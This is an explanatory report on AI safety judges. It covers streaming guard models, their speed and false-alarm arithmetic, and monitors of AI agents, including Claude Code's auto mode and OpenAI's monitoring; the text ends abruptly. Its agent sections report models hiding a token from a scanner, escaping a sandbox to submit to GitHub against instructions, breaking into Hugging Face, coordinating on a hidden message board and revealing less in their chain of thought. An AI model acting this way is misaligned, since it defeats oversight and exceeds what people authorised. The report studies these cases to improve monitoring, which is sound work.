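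The evidence that training helps is thinner. OpenAI's extra training helped gpt-oss-safeguard apply several policies at once. Alloula and colleagues single out Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard, both trained on fixed harm categories, for doing badly in the ball-sports test, and they don't include gpt-oss-safeguard. But both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did far worse than the general-purpose models when they had to read a whole policy with rules that depend on one another. None of the three studies trained a judge on such rules, or on policies that contradict common ideas of safety, so they can't show how much such training would help.

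Perfect steerability would also be risky. Some operators would want a judge to keep flagging child abuse material even if a badly written policy left it out. Alloula and colleagues warn that a more adaptable judge is also more vulnerable to false information. Such a judge would have to distinguish the operator's policy from text in which an attacker claims to change it.

Researchers could test whether judges apply the rules they are given by using pairs of policies that differ by one clause. Half of the policies would agree with common ideas of safety and half would contradict them. People would label in advance which verdicts should change between the two policies in a pair. Before showing a judge either policy, the researchers would ask it for the relevant facts, such as whether a reply mentions alcohol, and keep only the texts it read correctly. They would then count how many of the required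 changes the judge made and how many verdicts it changed that should have stayed the same.

The test should include an ordinary judge, one that sorts the rules itself before checking them individually, and one trained on similar policies that are not in the test. If the sorting or trained judge made 95% of the required changes and almost no others, on both kinds of policy, its supporters would be right that the problem can be repaired. If it identified the facts correctly but still failed to apply policies that contradict common ideas of safety, operators should stop relying on it to apply such rules. They could have the model report only the facts and let ordinary code apply the clause, as with the shop's refund on the clearance lamp, but code can't apply the bank's ban on misleading advice.

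## Whether the check can finish before the user sees the text

A chatbot usually shows its answer while the model is still writing it, so a check has only a moment to stop a bad sentence. Suppose the bank's assistant writes, "The share fund has done very well for five years, but it could fall just before you need the money." The part before the comma looks like the misleading advice that the bank forbids, but the full sentence is a sensible warning. A check that decides at the comma may therefore stop a good answer, while one that waits for the end may flag a bad answer after the customer has read it.

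An operator can check the whole response, every token, or every chunk, meaning a sentence or part of one. Here is how the options differ for an answer of 160 tokens in 16 chunks:

| When the check runs | Text it can use | Checks per answer | What the user has read when a flag comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the whole response | The complete answer | 1 | All of it, or nothing if the operator held it back |
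| After every token | The answer so far, often cut off mid-phrase | 160 | Everything up to the flag, unless the operator delays the display |
| After every chunk | The answer so far, up to a punctuation mark | 16 | Only the earlier chunks, if each one stays hidden until it passes |

Frequent checks can also use far more computing. A judge that rereads the answer from the start every 10 tokens processes 10 + 20 + … + 160 = 1,360 tokens to check a 160-token answer. For an answer ten times as long, it processes about 129,000 tokens. A check designed for streaming avoids this by keeping its earlier calculations and processing only the new text.

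### Qwen3Guard's two versions

Alibaba's Qwen team built two kinds of guard model, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Gen writes a verdict on a complete text, while Stream attaches small classifiers to a language model and rates each token as it arrives. Both can also rate text as "controversial", a verdict between safe and unsafe.

To train Stream, the Qwen team had to know where in an answer the harm begins, but most datasets label only complete answers. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes the same mismatch in streaming checks generally. The Qwen team had several language models continue each answer from each token. If Gen rated at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial, another model judged whether the text so far was unsafe, without guessing what came next. The team marked the harm as starting at the first token that met both conditions.

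Stream flags an answer only when it rates two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial, so one odd token can't stop an answer. Its average F1 was about two points below Gen's. People marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and Stream's first flag fell within that sentence 86% of the time. It did worse when the text included a model's reasoning, which is long and informal, detecting unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of those cases.

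### SentGuard's hidden buffer

SentGuard, which Yu and colleagues at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in June 2026, checks an answer in chunks and hides each one until it passes. The system buffers the model's tokens until it reaches a punctuation mark, then sends the guard the user's question and the whole answer so far. While the guard decides, the model writes the next chunk into the buffer. The user sees the first chunk if it passes; otherwise, the system can end the answer there.

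When a guard checks each chunk before releasing it, the user never sees the chunk that triggered the flag. But the earlier chunks are already on the screen, so a guard that detects a dangerous recipe at step three has already released steps one and two.

Yu and colleagues call the chunks sentences, but their software also cuts at commas, and the average chunk is only about 10 tokens long. The software would check the bank's warning at the comma. It also doesn't treat decimals specially, so it can cut "3.5" in two.

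A guard trained only on complete answers has little training on partial ones. Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe to provide it, a dataset of about 62,000 examples, of which roughly 53,000 are partial answers. For example, if a harmful answer has 16 chunks and the harm begins in the sixth, the dataset includes two openings labelled safe, one ending at chunk 5 and one ending earlier, and four versions labelled unsafe, ending at chunks 6, 7, 8 and 16. The change of label between chunks 5 and 6 trains the guard when to act. For a harmless answer, the dataset includes an early fragment and the full text, both labelled safe.

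When its training included partial answers, SentGuard caught 89% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest, a public benchmark, within two chunks, compared with 61% when it didn't. Yu and colleagues argue that the guard didn't simply become stricter, because it also caught more answers at later chunks. But a stricter guard would do that too, and their comparison leaves out false positives, so it can't rule out that explanation.

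### How much waiting the check adds

Let N be the number of tokens in the answer, M the number of chunks, v the model's speed in tokens per second and D the time the guard takes per check. Yu and colleagues estimate the total time for an answer that the guard never stops:

writing time: T = N / v

one check after the response: T + D

a check after every chunk, with the model waiting: T + M × D

a check after every chunk, in parallel with the model: T + (M − 1) × Δ + D

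where Δ = max(0, D − (N/M)/v)

Δ is the part of each check that doesn't overlap with the model's writing time. The final D is there because the model has already finished writing when the last check runs.

At 50 tokens per second, the model writes 160 tokens in 3.2 seconds and each 10-token chunk in 0.2 seconds. SentGuard's average check took 36 milliseconds, which is shorter than the time to write the next chunk, so Δ is zero. For a guard that takes 500 milliseconds, Δ is 0.3 seconds, and the parallel total is 3.2 + 15 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 8.2 seconds. The table also shows when the first words appear if the operator displays only checked text.

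| Method | Total, 36 ms guard | First words, 36 ms guard | Total, 500 ms guard | First words, 500 ms guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the response | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | 3.7 s | 3.7 s |
| Every chunk, model waits | 3.78 s | 0.24 s | 11.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Every chunk, in parallel | 3.24 s | 0.24 s | 8.2 s | 0.7 s |

With the fast guard, parallel checking takes no longer overall than a single check at the end, and the user starts reading three seconds sooner. With the slow guard, it takes more than twice as long as a single check, because the guard falls further behind with every chunk. The operator could avoid most of this delay by having the guard check everything in the buffer whenever it becomes free. The guard would then run seven checks instead of 16 and finish at 3.7 seconds, although the text would arrive in bursts.

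To keep up, a guard must check each chunk within (N/M)/v, or 200 milliseconds in this example. A faster model lowers that limit to 31 milliseconds at 320 tokens per second, and even SentGuard then adds about a tenth of a second in total. These estimates come from replayed answers and assume an average checking time, so they leave out queues on a busy server.

### How early the guards catch harm

Yu and colleagues ran SentGuard and seven other models on growing portions of each answer. In each cell below, the first number is the share of harmful answers caught within two chunks, and the second is the share of safe answers wrongly flagged at any point.

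| Test set | SentGuard | Qwen3Guard Gen | Qwen3Guard Stream | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% / 7.9% | 79.8% / 14.0% | 76.6% / 10.8% | 77.9% / 24.6% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% / 15.2% | 95.0% / 20.2% | 92.0% / 15.3% | 93.5% / 29.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% / 4.6% | 91.0% / 5.2% | 89.7% / 3.8% | 89.7% / 11.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% / 4.5% | 71.5% / 7.9% | 52.8% / 4.0% | 39.4% / 16.3% |
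| StreamSafe | 89.8% / 4.8% | 52.0% / 45.4% | 36.9% / 12.6% | 31.1% / 7.4% |

(SentGuard's 4.8% is worked out from its reported average over the five sets.)

SentGuard's large lead on StreamSafe is expected, because the researchers built that dataset and trained SentGuard on other examples from it. On the other four sets, SentGuard caught an average of 91% of unsafe answers within two chunks and wrongly flagged 8% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard Stream wrongly flagged about as many but caught only 78% that early. GPT-5.5, which was given a prompt but no special training, caught 75% and wrongly flagged 20%. SentGuard still leads on outside data, but by less than the headline average suggests, and much of that lead comes from WildGuardTest.

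Early detection can also be misleading, because detection is timed from the start of the answer, not from where the harm begins. A guard that flags every answer to an alarming question will look very fast. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, a report from the company Astroware AI, tested their own per-token guard for this fault. They wrote 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The first version of the guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, neither in 40.4%, and only the safe answer in none. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began, so it was apparently judging the prompt.

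The cause was the training data. Because 98% of the unsafe answers in it were harmful from the first word, the guard could do well in training without reading far into an answer. Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy on matched safe and unsafe answers and averaged its weights with the original's. Across six public benchmarks, the averaged model wrongly flagged 14.3% of safe answers, down from 23.0%, and missed 19.5% of unsafe ones, down from 30.2%. These figures somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the researchers had used the guard's mistakes on the same benchmarks to design the extra training. In an earlier round, the copy trained only on matched answers was better at detecting harm that began midway, but worse on the benchmarks overall. A company that picks a guard by its benchmark score could therefore choose one that detects such harm less reliably.

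### False alarms accumulate

A streaming check gets many chances to make a mistake. *NExT-Guard* (2026) gives the usual scoring rule, under which an answer counts as unsafe if the guard flags it at any point. If each of n checks wrongly flags safe text with probability f, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

F = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If each check has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, an answer checked in 16 chunks has a 7.7% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.995^16). With 160 checks, the chance is 55%. To keep false alarms to 0.5% of 16-chunk answers, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.03% per check.

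In practice, errors on neighbouring chunks overlap, because each check covers mostly the same text as the one before. If they overlapped completely, the rate would stay at 0.5%. The true rate for a given guard lies between the two figures, and measuring it requires testing the guard on partial answers.

In tests by Yu and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-Gen reached an F1 of 95.3% on complete StreamSafe answers. The set has 683 safe and 517 unsafe answers, so at that score the guard can have wrongly flagged at most about 7.5% of the safe ones. When it judged the same safe answers chunk by chunk, it wrongly flagged 45.4% of them at some point. An operator therefore can't assume that a guard that scores well on finished answers will still work well when it is run repeatedly on partial ones.

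A guardrail that acts only after several flagged tokens in a row avoids reacting to isolated errors but can miss very short answers. The multilingual version of HaloGuard needs three flagged tokens in a row, so it can't stop a harmful answer of one or two tokens. The English version also acts on a single token if its score reaches 97.5%.

### Predicting where an answer is heading

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, introduced StreamGuard in April. It estimates how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be, so that the system can stop before the harm appears. For a prompt x and a partial answer y, the training target is the average harm score of K possible continuations c₁, …, c_K:

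V(x, y) = (1/K) × Σ_k O(x, y + c_k)

O is the score, from 0 to 1, that a judge gives the completed answer. In the standard setup, four open models each write four continuations and Qwen3Guard scores all 16. One of the researchers' examples is an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". These words contain no instructions, so a guard trained to find the start of the harm may rate them safe. If 12 of the 16 continuations scored 1 and the rest scored 0, StreamGuard's target would be the average, 0.75. StreamGuard flags an answer only after two high scores in a row, with a default threshold of 0.5.

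A guard that acts on a forecast will stop some answers that would have stayed harmless. If its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, a quarter of the answers given a 0.75 chance of harm would have turned out fine, for example because the model went on to refuse. *FreoStream* (2026) raises the same concern about streaming guards in general, which can block an answer based on a fragment even though the model was about to respond safely and helpfully.

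Kavumba and colleagues tried different ways of combining the continuation scores, and their results show the trade-off. "In time" means by the end of the first unsafe sentence. The last column covers harmless answers from XSTest that are worded like harmful ones.

| Guard (8 billion parameters) | Unsafe answers stopped in time | Unsafe answers never stopped | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
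| StreamGuard, trained on the highest score | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, trained on the average score | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, trained on the lowest score | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3Guard Stream | 89.9% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

The standard version, which uses the average, caught more than Qwen3Guard Stream without raising more false alarms. Its average F1 on six output benchmarks was also higher, 81.9% compared with 80.4%. This is fair evidence that forecasting doesn't make a guard too quick to flag text that contains alarming words.

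It doesn't answer the objection, though. The timing test contains only unsafe answers, and a flag raised before any harm appears counts as on time. In 91% of these answers the first sentence was already unsafe, so StreamGuard rarely had to predict far ahead. A better test would use answers with worrying openings and harmless endings, like the safe halves of HaloGuard's pairs.

The forecasts also depend on which models write the continuations. The Qwen team warned that language models can produce harmful continuations from harmless text, so it added a second judge that is given only the text so far. StreamGuard has no such step. If the models that wrote its training continuations produce harmful text more readily than the model it guards, StreamGuard will overestimate the danger. A hidden buffer removes much of the need to forecast, since the guard can wait for the harmful words to appear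 without the user seeing them.

### Which judges are fast enough

Fixed text rules easily keep up with a stream. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a way to enforce them on streamed text with exactly the same result as checking a buffered answer. This holds only for a narrow, stated policy and not for paraphrases. Activation probes can also keep up with a stream.

Small per-token classifiers are usually fast enough. StreamGuard's versions took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision on an H100, a high-end NVIDIA chip, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 9.8 milliseconds to write each token. If r is the time per decision and g the time per token, Kavumba and colleagues estimate the number of extra tokens the user sees before a flag takes effect as

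extra tokens = max(0, ⌈r/g⌉ − 1)

The brackets mean rounding up. The result is zero for every version of StreamGuard. At 50 tokens per second, a judge that takes 500 milliseconds would let through 24 more tokens, even with no backlog. These figures include only the time taken to compute a decision. If the guard doesn't detect the harm until several words after it begins, the user sees those words too, so Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for the most severe dangers.

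Reported speeds can understate how long a check takes. Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard needs 0.37 milliseconds per token per answer when it monitors 64 answers at once. They divide the 23.7 milliseconds that one step takes by 64, but the next verdict on each answer still takes the full 23.7 milliseconds. A model writing 50 tokens per second produces one every 20 milliseconds, so the guard would slowly fall behind unless it sometimes processed two tokens together.

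Guard models that return only a short verdict can check chunks, as SentGuard does. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that its label-only guard, checking sentence by sentence, stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 88% of the harmful text. For these results, the guard used a threshold chosen for early detection, not the one used to keep false positives low. Jev-Guard's 58-millisecond verdict would also fit within the 200-millisecond limit, but its full review takes 240 milliseconds and would slightly exceed it.

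Judges that write out their reasoning are too slow to check every chunk. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard took about 8 seconds per item even at low effort, so a user would wait roughly 11 seconds for a 160-token answer if the operator held it back until the check finished. These judges can still review answers after the user has seen them. That may be soon enough to stop someone who needs weeks of answers to build a weapon, but it does little for a person who has just read instructions for self-harm.

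This leaves a gap for companies with their own rules. SentGuard, StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard Stream were all trained on fixed definitions of harm, while Kavumba and colleagues point out that guards that adapt to a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, generally need the complete answer. The bank could run a fast guard on every chunk and pause the answer for a slower judge that applies its policy only when the fast guard's confidence was low. When the label-only guard for text and images passed on the half of its cases with the lowest confidence, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. At that rate, though, the bank's customers would wait several seconds for half their answers, and the fast guard could still be confident but wrong about a rule it was never trained on.

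## Whether one AI can supervise another that takes actions

When a model takes actions, the check has to finish before the software carries out the tool call, because some actions, such as deleting a file that has no backup, can't be undone. If a bank's chatbot gives bad advice, a slower judge can still catch it in time for the bank to send a correction.

Harm can also come from steps that look harmless one at a time. Opening a customer list, compressing a file and uploading it are each routine, but together they can amount to theft. The same command can also be right or wrong depending on who asked for it. Deleting a folder may do serious damage if the user didn't want it gone, so the judge has to know what the user authorised.

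### What a monitor can read

Here, a monitor is an AI judge that follows an agent's work. It can read the proposed action, the sequence of actions so far, or the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

Reading a proposed action lets a monitor see what is about to happen while there is still time to stop it. Some commands, such as one that wipes a disk, are alarming in almost any context. Most are not, and a monitor that reads each command separately can miss their combined effect.

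OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that tried to extract other systems' private solutions from the server that graded them. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it detected an authentication token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and had the program join them as it ran, so the whole token never appeared in what the scanner checked. Each step could pass inspection on its own, but the sequence shows an agent working around a block.

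The chain of thought can show the purpose of an action. In this case, the model wrote openly that it was circumventing the scanner. The reasoning is most useful when actions are ambiguous. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that if a model does badly at safety research, its actions alone can't show whether it lacks the ability or is holding back on purpose. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than reading only actions and outputs.

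A model's written reasoning does not always describe its goals accurately, as Fortune (2026) noted in reporting on OpenAI's plans. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to lie in that reasoning.

### A deletion that only the conversation forbids

Suppose the insurance company's employee begins a long session by telling the agent that the folder `claims/2024/scans` holds the only copies of some paper records, and that it must leave the folder alone until Friday's audit. Two hours later she writes, "The disk is nearly full. Please free up some space." The agent lists the folders by size and proposes this command, which deletes the folder and everything in it:

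`rm -r claims/2024/scans`

| What the monitor reads | What it learns | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The command | The agent is deleting a folder in its own workspace | Allow, unless it blocks all such deletions |
| All the agent's actions | The agent picked the largest folder and made no copy | Allow, perhaps with a doubt about the missing backup |
| The chain of thought | "The user needs space, and these are the largest old files" | Allow |
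| The command and the user's messages | She told the agent to leave this folder alone until Friday | Block |

The chain of thought looks innocent because the agent has lost track of an instruction from two hours earlier. This is a realistic failure, since OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. If the agent had remembered and written, "She said to leave these, but nothing else is big enough," a monitor could have caught the problem from the reasoning alone. (A read-only setting on the folder would have prevented the deletion without any judge, if someone had thought to set it.)

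Delegation can hide the fact that the user never authorised an action. If an agent hands a clean-up to a second agent with the order "Delete the scans folder", that order takes the place of the user's message in the second agent's session, so the deletion looks authorised. The monitor for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, therefore checks the order when the first agent gives it. Before the results go back to the first agent, the monitor also reviews everything the second agent did.

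### Claude Code's auto mode

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many stop paying attention to what they are approving. Auto mode hands the decision to a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Ordinary software first allows read-only tools and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review through version control. Most other actions, including all shell commands (such as the deletion above), go to the classifier. It is instructed to err towards blocking and answers with a single token, allow or block. If it answers "block", the same model rereads the material and reasons before it decides. Its prompt has more than 20 rules on what to block, a few exceptions and a description of which systems to trust. Anything the agent chose for itself counts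 as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool outputs because attackers can hide instructions in them. Putting both back made the classifier worse on a test of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user wanted. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

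This design has a drawback when the user gives permission in a reply. If the agent asks in an ordinary message whether it may delete the scans folder and the employee answers "yes", the classifier receives the "yes" without the question.

Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | Number of actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions from staff sessions, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
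| Real overeager actions, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Machine-generated attempts to leak data, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most important figure, but it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

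The second stage removes 95% of the false alarms. It also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught, compared with one in 25 of the attempts to leak data. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something else for the user's consent. For example, a user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no wording that did more good than harm.

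False alarms do little damage because a blocked agent is told why and can try something safer. This matters in long sessions because, if errors are independent, a session with 200 classified actions has a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block. The software stops the agent and alerts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of one customer team's sessions included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. But the figure only measures how often sessions included a block, and would be the same if every block had been wrong.

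An outside stress test gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios built from four server-maintenance tasks, such as cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs. The requests varied in how specific they were, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. The agent took 253 actions. It lacked the authority for 142 of them, and auto mode let 115 of those (81%) through. Auto mode also blocked 20% of the legitimate actions.

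The classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised actions among the 160 actions that reached it. Together, the figures imply that it missed 64 of 91, and that simpler rules let another 51 through before the classifier could check them. Anthropic could reduce those 51 misses by sending more actions to the classifier. The other 64 show the problem of mistaken consent again, on a larger scale.

The test shows that the 17% figure may not hold for vague requests about shared servers. It doesn't show that auto mode misses 70% or 81% of overeager actions in normal use, because the scenarios deliberately probe unclear authority. Another Claude model also labelled the actions, though people verified its work. The published evidence broadly supports Anthropic's advice, which recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise turn off permission checks and warns against using it to replace careful human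 review of high-stakes systems.

### Monitoring the whole sequence

In another incident, OpenAI had its long-running model compete on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then made the GitHub submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

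After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence as it grows and checks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When an agent spends an hour on failed escape attempts, such a monitor has many chances to detect them before the final step. The user may be the weak point, since Claude Code's users readily approve requests.

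OpenAI tested its safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI published no miss rate or false-alarm rate. The comparison is also less exact because the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the reruns.

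The severity ratings are open to question too. In one of the missed cases, the model's commands kept hanging, so it ran a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out and did nothing. OpenAI rated this case low-severity, although only luck prevented damage.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, it found evidence that agents in its own security tests had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they try to exploit software vulnerabilities. They escaped their isolated environment through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July while looking for the benchmark's answers.

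In its August technical report, OpenAI explains that it had switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents also ran without auto-review, the counterpart of auto mode in OpenAI's programming tool Codex, in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions. OpenAI did monitor chains of thought at the time, but mainly for internal coding work, and this test fell outside it. That left network restrictions, which the agents got around, and conventional security alarms, which went off three times:

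| Date | What raised the alarm | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning of network ports | Traced it to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Trouble at Artifactory, which had gone down under the agents' activity | Found that agents had gained administrator access, rebuilt the service and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls linked to Artifactory | Stopped the tests and, a day later, connected them to Hugging Face |

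An internal team had also noticed agents leaving each other messages in Artifactory and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The first two alarms came before the break-in, so better detection alone would not have been enough, because people also had to understand what the alarms meant and stop the tests.

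OpenAI later ran auto-review on some of the recorded sessions and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. It also says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about trying to deceive the benchmark's grader. But OpenAI made both claims after studying the incident, and recognising an unfamiliar attack as it happens is much harder. A fair test would also count how often the monitor pages the team about harmless work, since a team that gets many false alarms could dismiss a page as it did on 27 June.

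OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system as a cascade. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine individual actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

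At 04:35 on 11 July, an agent uploaded a booby-trapped dataset to Hugging Face. By 05:04, agents had posted Hugging Face's working credentials on their message board. A response an hour after the upload would have been too late to protect the credentials, though it might have prevented most of the next two days' intrusion. Responding to earlier signs would have left more time, since the agents had reached the internet by 8 July.

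The monitor also has to connect what different agents do. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Some found credentials and others used them, so a monitor that reads one agent's sequence at a time could miss how their actions combined into an attack. OpenAI now plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate.

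### A chain of thought that reveals less

OpenAI's new monitoring relies partly on models describing what they are doing in their written reasoning, or chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI judged that models' control over their own chains of thought was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring for the time being. Six months later it released GPT-6 Astra and reported that monitors could learn substantially less from the chain of thought than before. Forkast, citing OpenAI's figures, reports that Astra scored 60.9% for controlling its reasoning, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of the misbehaviour.

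Simply telling Astra that a monitor is present can make it write less reasoning, which sometimes lets it escape detection. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, in which case the monitor has only its actions to read. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside innocent-looking text, so the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Most of these results come from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that many highly destructive actions would be obvious without the chain of thought, so losing it matters most for subtle misbehaviour.

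The cause of Astra's greater control over its chain of thought is in dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a new technique, recurrent depth, in which part of the reasoning never appears in natural language. Pachocki and several colleagues accused The Information, which broke the story, of causing undue alarm. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture isn't the cause, but it is still looking for what is.

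OpenAI regards training a model to behave well as the main protection, and monitoring as an additional layer that also helps the company find where training has failed. It has extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. But Tomek Korbak, a member of its technical staff, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

Some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from the kind of monitoring that has become less reliable. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. The monitor judged the runs by their chains of thought, so a less revealing chain of thought could lower the count without any change in behaviour. A fall in the monitor's recall from 90% to 42% would produce the whole difference.

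Tests of actions suggest much of the improvement is real. After auto-review refused an action, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. On very hard hacking tasks with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, Sol tried the shortcut 55% of the time and Astra never did.

In simulated hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often asked the user for permission first. In some cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, which it had recognised as automated. This mistake resembles the auto mode classifier's, which suggests that a monitor could misread consent in the same cases as the agent it supervises.

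### What data from real use would show

The companies that run these agents already have most of what they need for a better test. They could sample real actions, including many that the monitor allowed, and ask the users who gave the instructions whether they had authorised each one. If one action in 1,000 is unauthorised, finding 200 unauthorised actions would mean checking 200,000, so the sample should concentrate on deletions, payments and uploads. With 200 unauthorised actions, a miss rate of 17% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

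The companies should then run monitors on the same sessions at equal false-alarm rates, varying whether the monitor sees the chain of thought and whether it sees one action or the whole sequence. For each unauthorised action, they should record when the monitor gave its verdict, when the harm became irreversible and how people responded to any alert. They also need reports from outside the monitor, such as user complaints and break-ins that other companies detect, because a monitor's own records don't show the actions it missed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder.

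Comparing the monitor's results with and without the chain of thought would show how much harder Astra is to supervise because it writes down so little of its reasoning. For ordinary office and coding work, a monitor that reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions might catch nearly every irreversible mistake before it happens, and the missing reasoning would then be tolerable. But if many serious problems could be detected only from the reasoning, a company whose next model wrote down even less would have to restrict what that model could do without a person's approval.

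## What record lets someone check a decision

A company can learn from its judge's mistakes only if it keeps a record of the judge's inputs and verdicts. Customers need that record too. Suppose the shop's chatbot offers a customer £40 back on her card for a lamp, and the judge blocks the reply because the shop gives only store credit for clearance items. She complains that she paid full price. To settle the complaint, someone must find out which rule the judge applied, what facts it used and whether repeating the check would give the same verdict.

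### Where a policy citation comes from

A policy citation is the clause given as the reason for a decision. It can be a category code from a classifier, a clause cited by a judge that read the policy, or a rule that ordinary software ran.

Llama Guard 3 returns category codes, such as S10 for hate. The code identifies the section of the policy that was violated, but not the words that violated it, and such labels can be unstable. Hu and colleagues had Jev-Guard sort 24 agent actions into categories. It got 23 right, but 18 when they listed the same categories in reverse order. When they split some categories into finer ones, reading a file called `passwords_0.json` should have moved from "credential access" to "password file access", but Jev-Guard labeled it a "benign workspace action".

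A judge that reads the policy can name a clause, as LPG does when it returns "unsafe, policy 2". The shop can then look up clause 2 and see whether it fits. But the model generates the clause number like any other text, so the number may be plausible even if something else caused the verdict. This is a concern with LPG because Li and colleagues gave its teacher model the correct verdict and clause before it wrote the example reasoning for the training data. This kept the reasoning consistent with the verdict, but the examples justify a known answer rather than record how a model reached one.

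When software runs a rule, the rule directly determines the decision. If an order record is marked "clearance", the shop's code blocks any refund to a card and cites the rule in the same step. Anyone can rerun the code on the same record and get the same result, though the record could still be wrong or the rule could be a bad one.

A log can be wrong even about these causes. In Temporal's moderation guide, code can override a model's verdict, but it skips its own checks if the model has already decided to block a post. If the model blocks a post for abuse and the post also contains an e-mail address, the log includes only the model's reasons. Someone counting privacy violations from the log would miss that post.

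Jev-Guard's design could lead to the opposite error. Its permission check never reads the policy behind the diagnosis, so a log that showed that policy beside a blocked action would cite a rule that can't have caused the block.

### Taking the cited clause away

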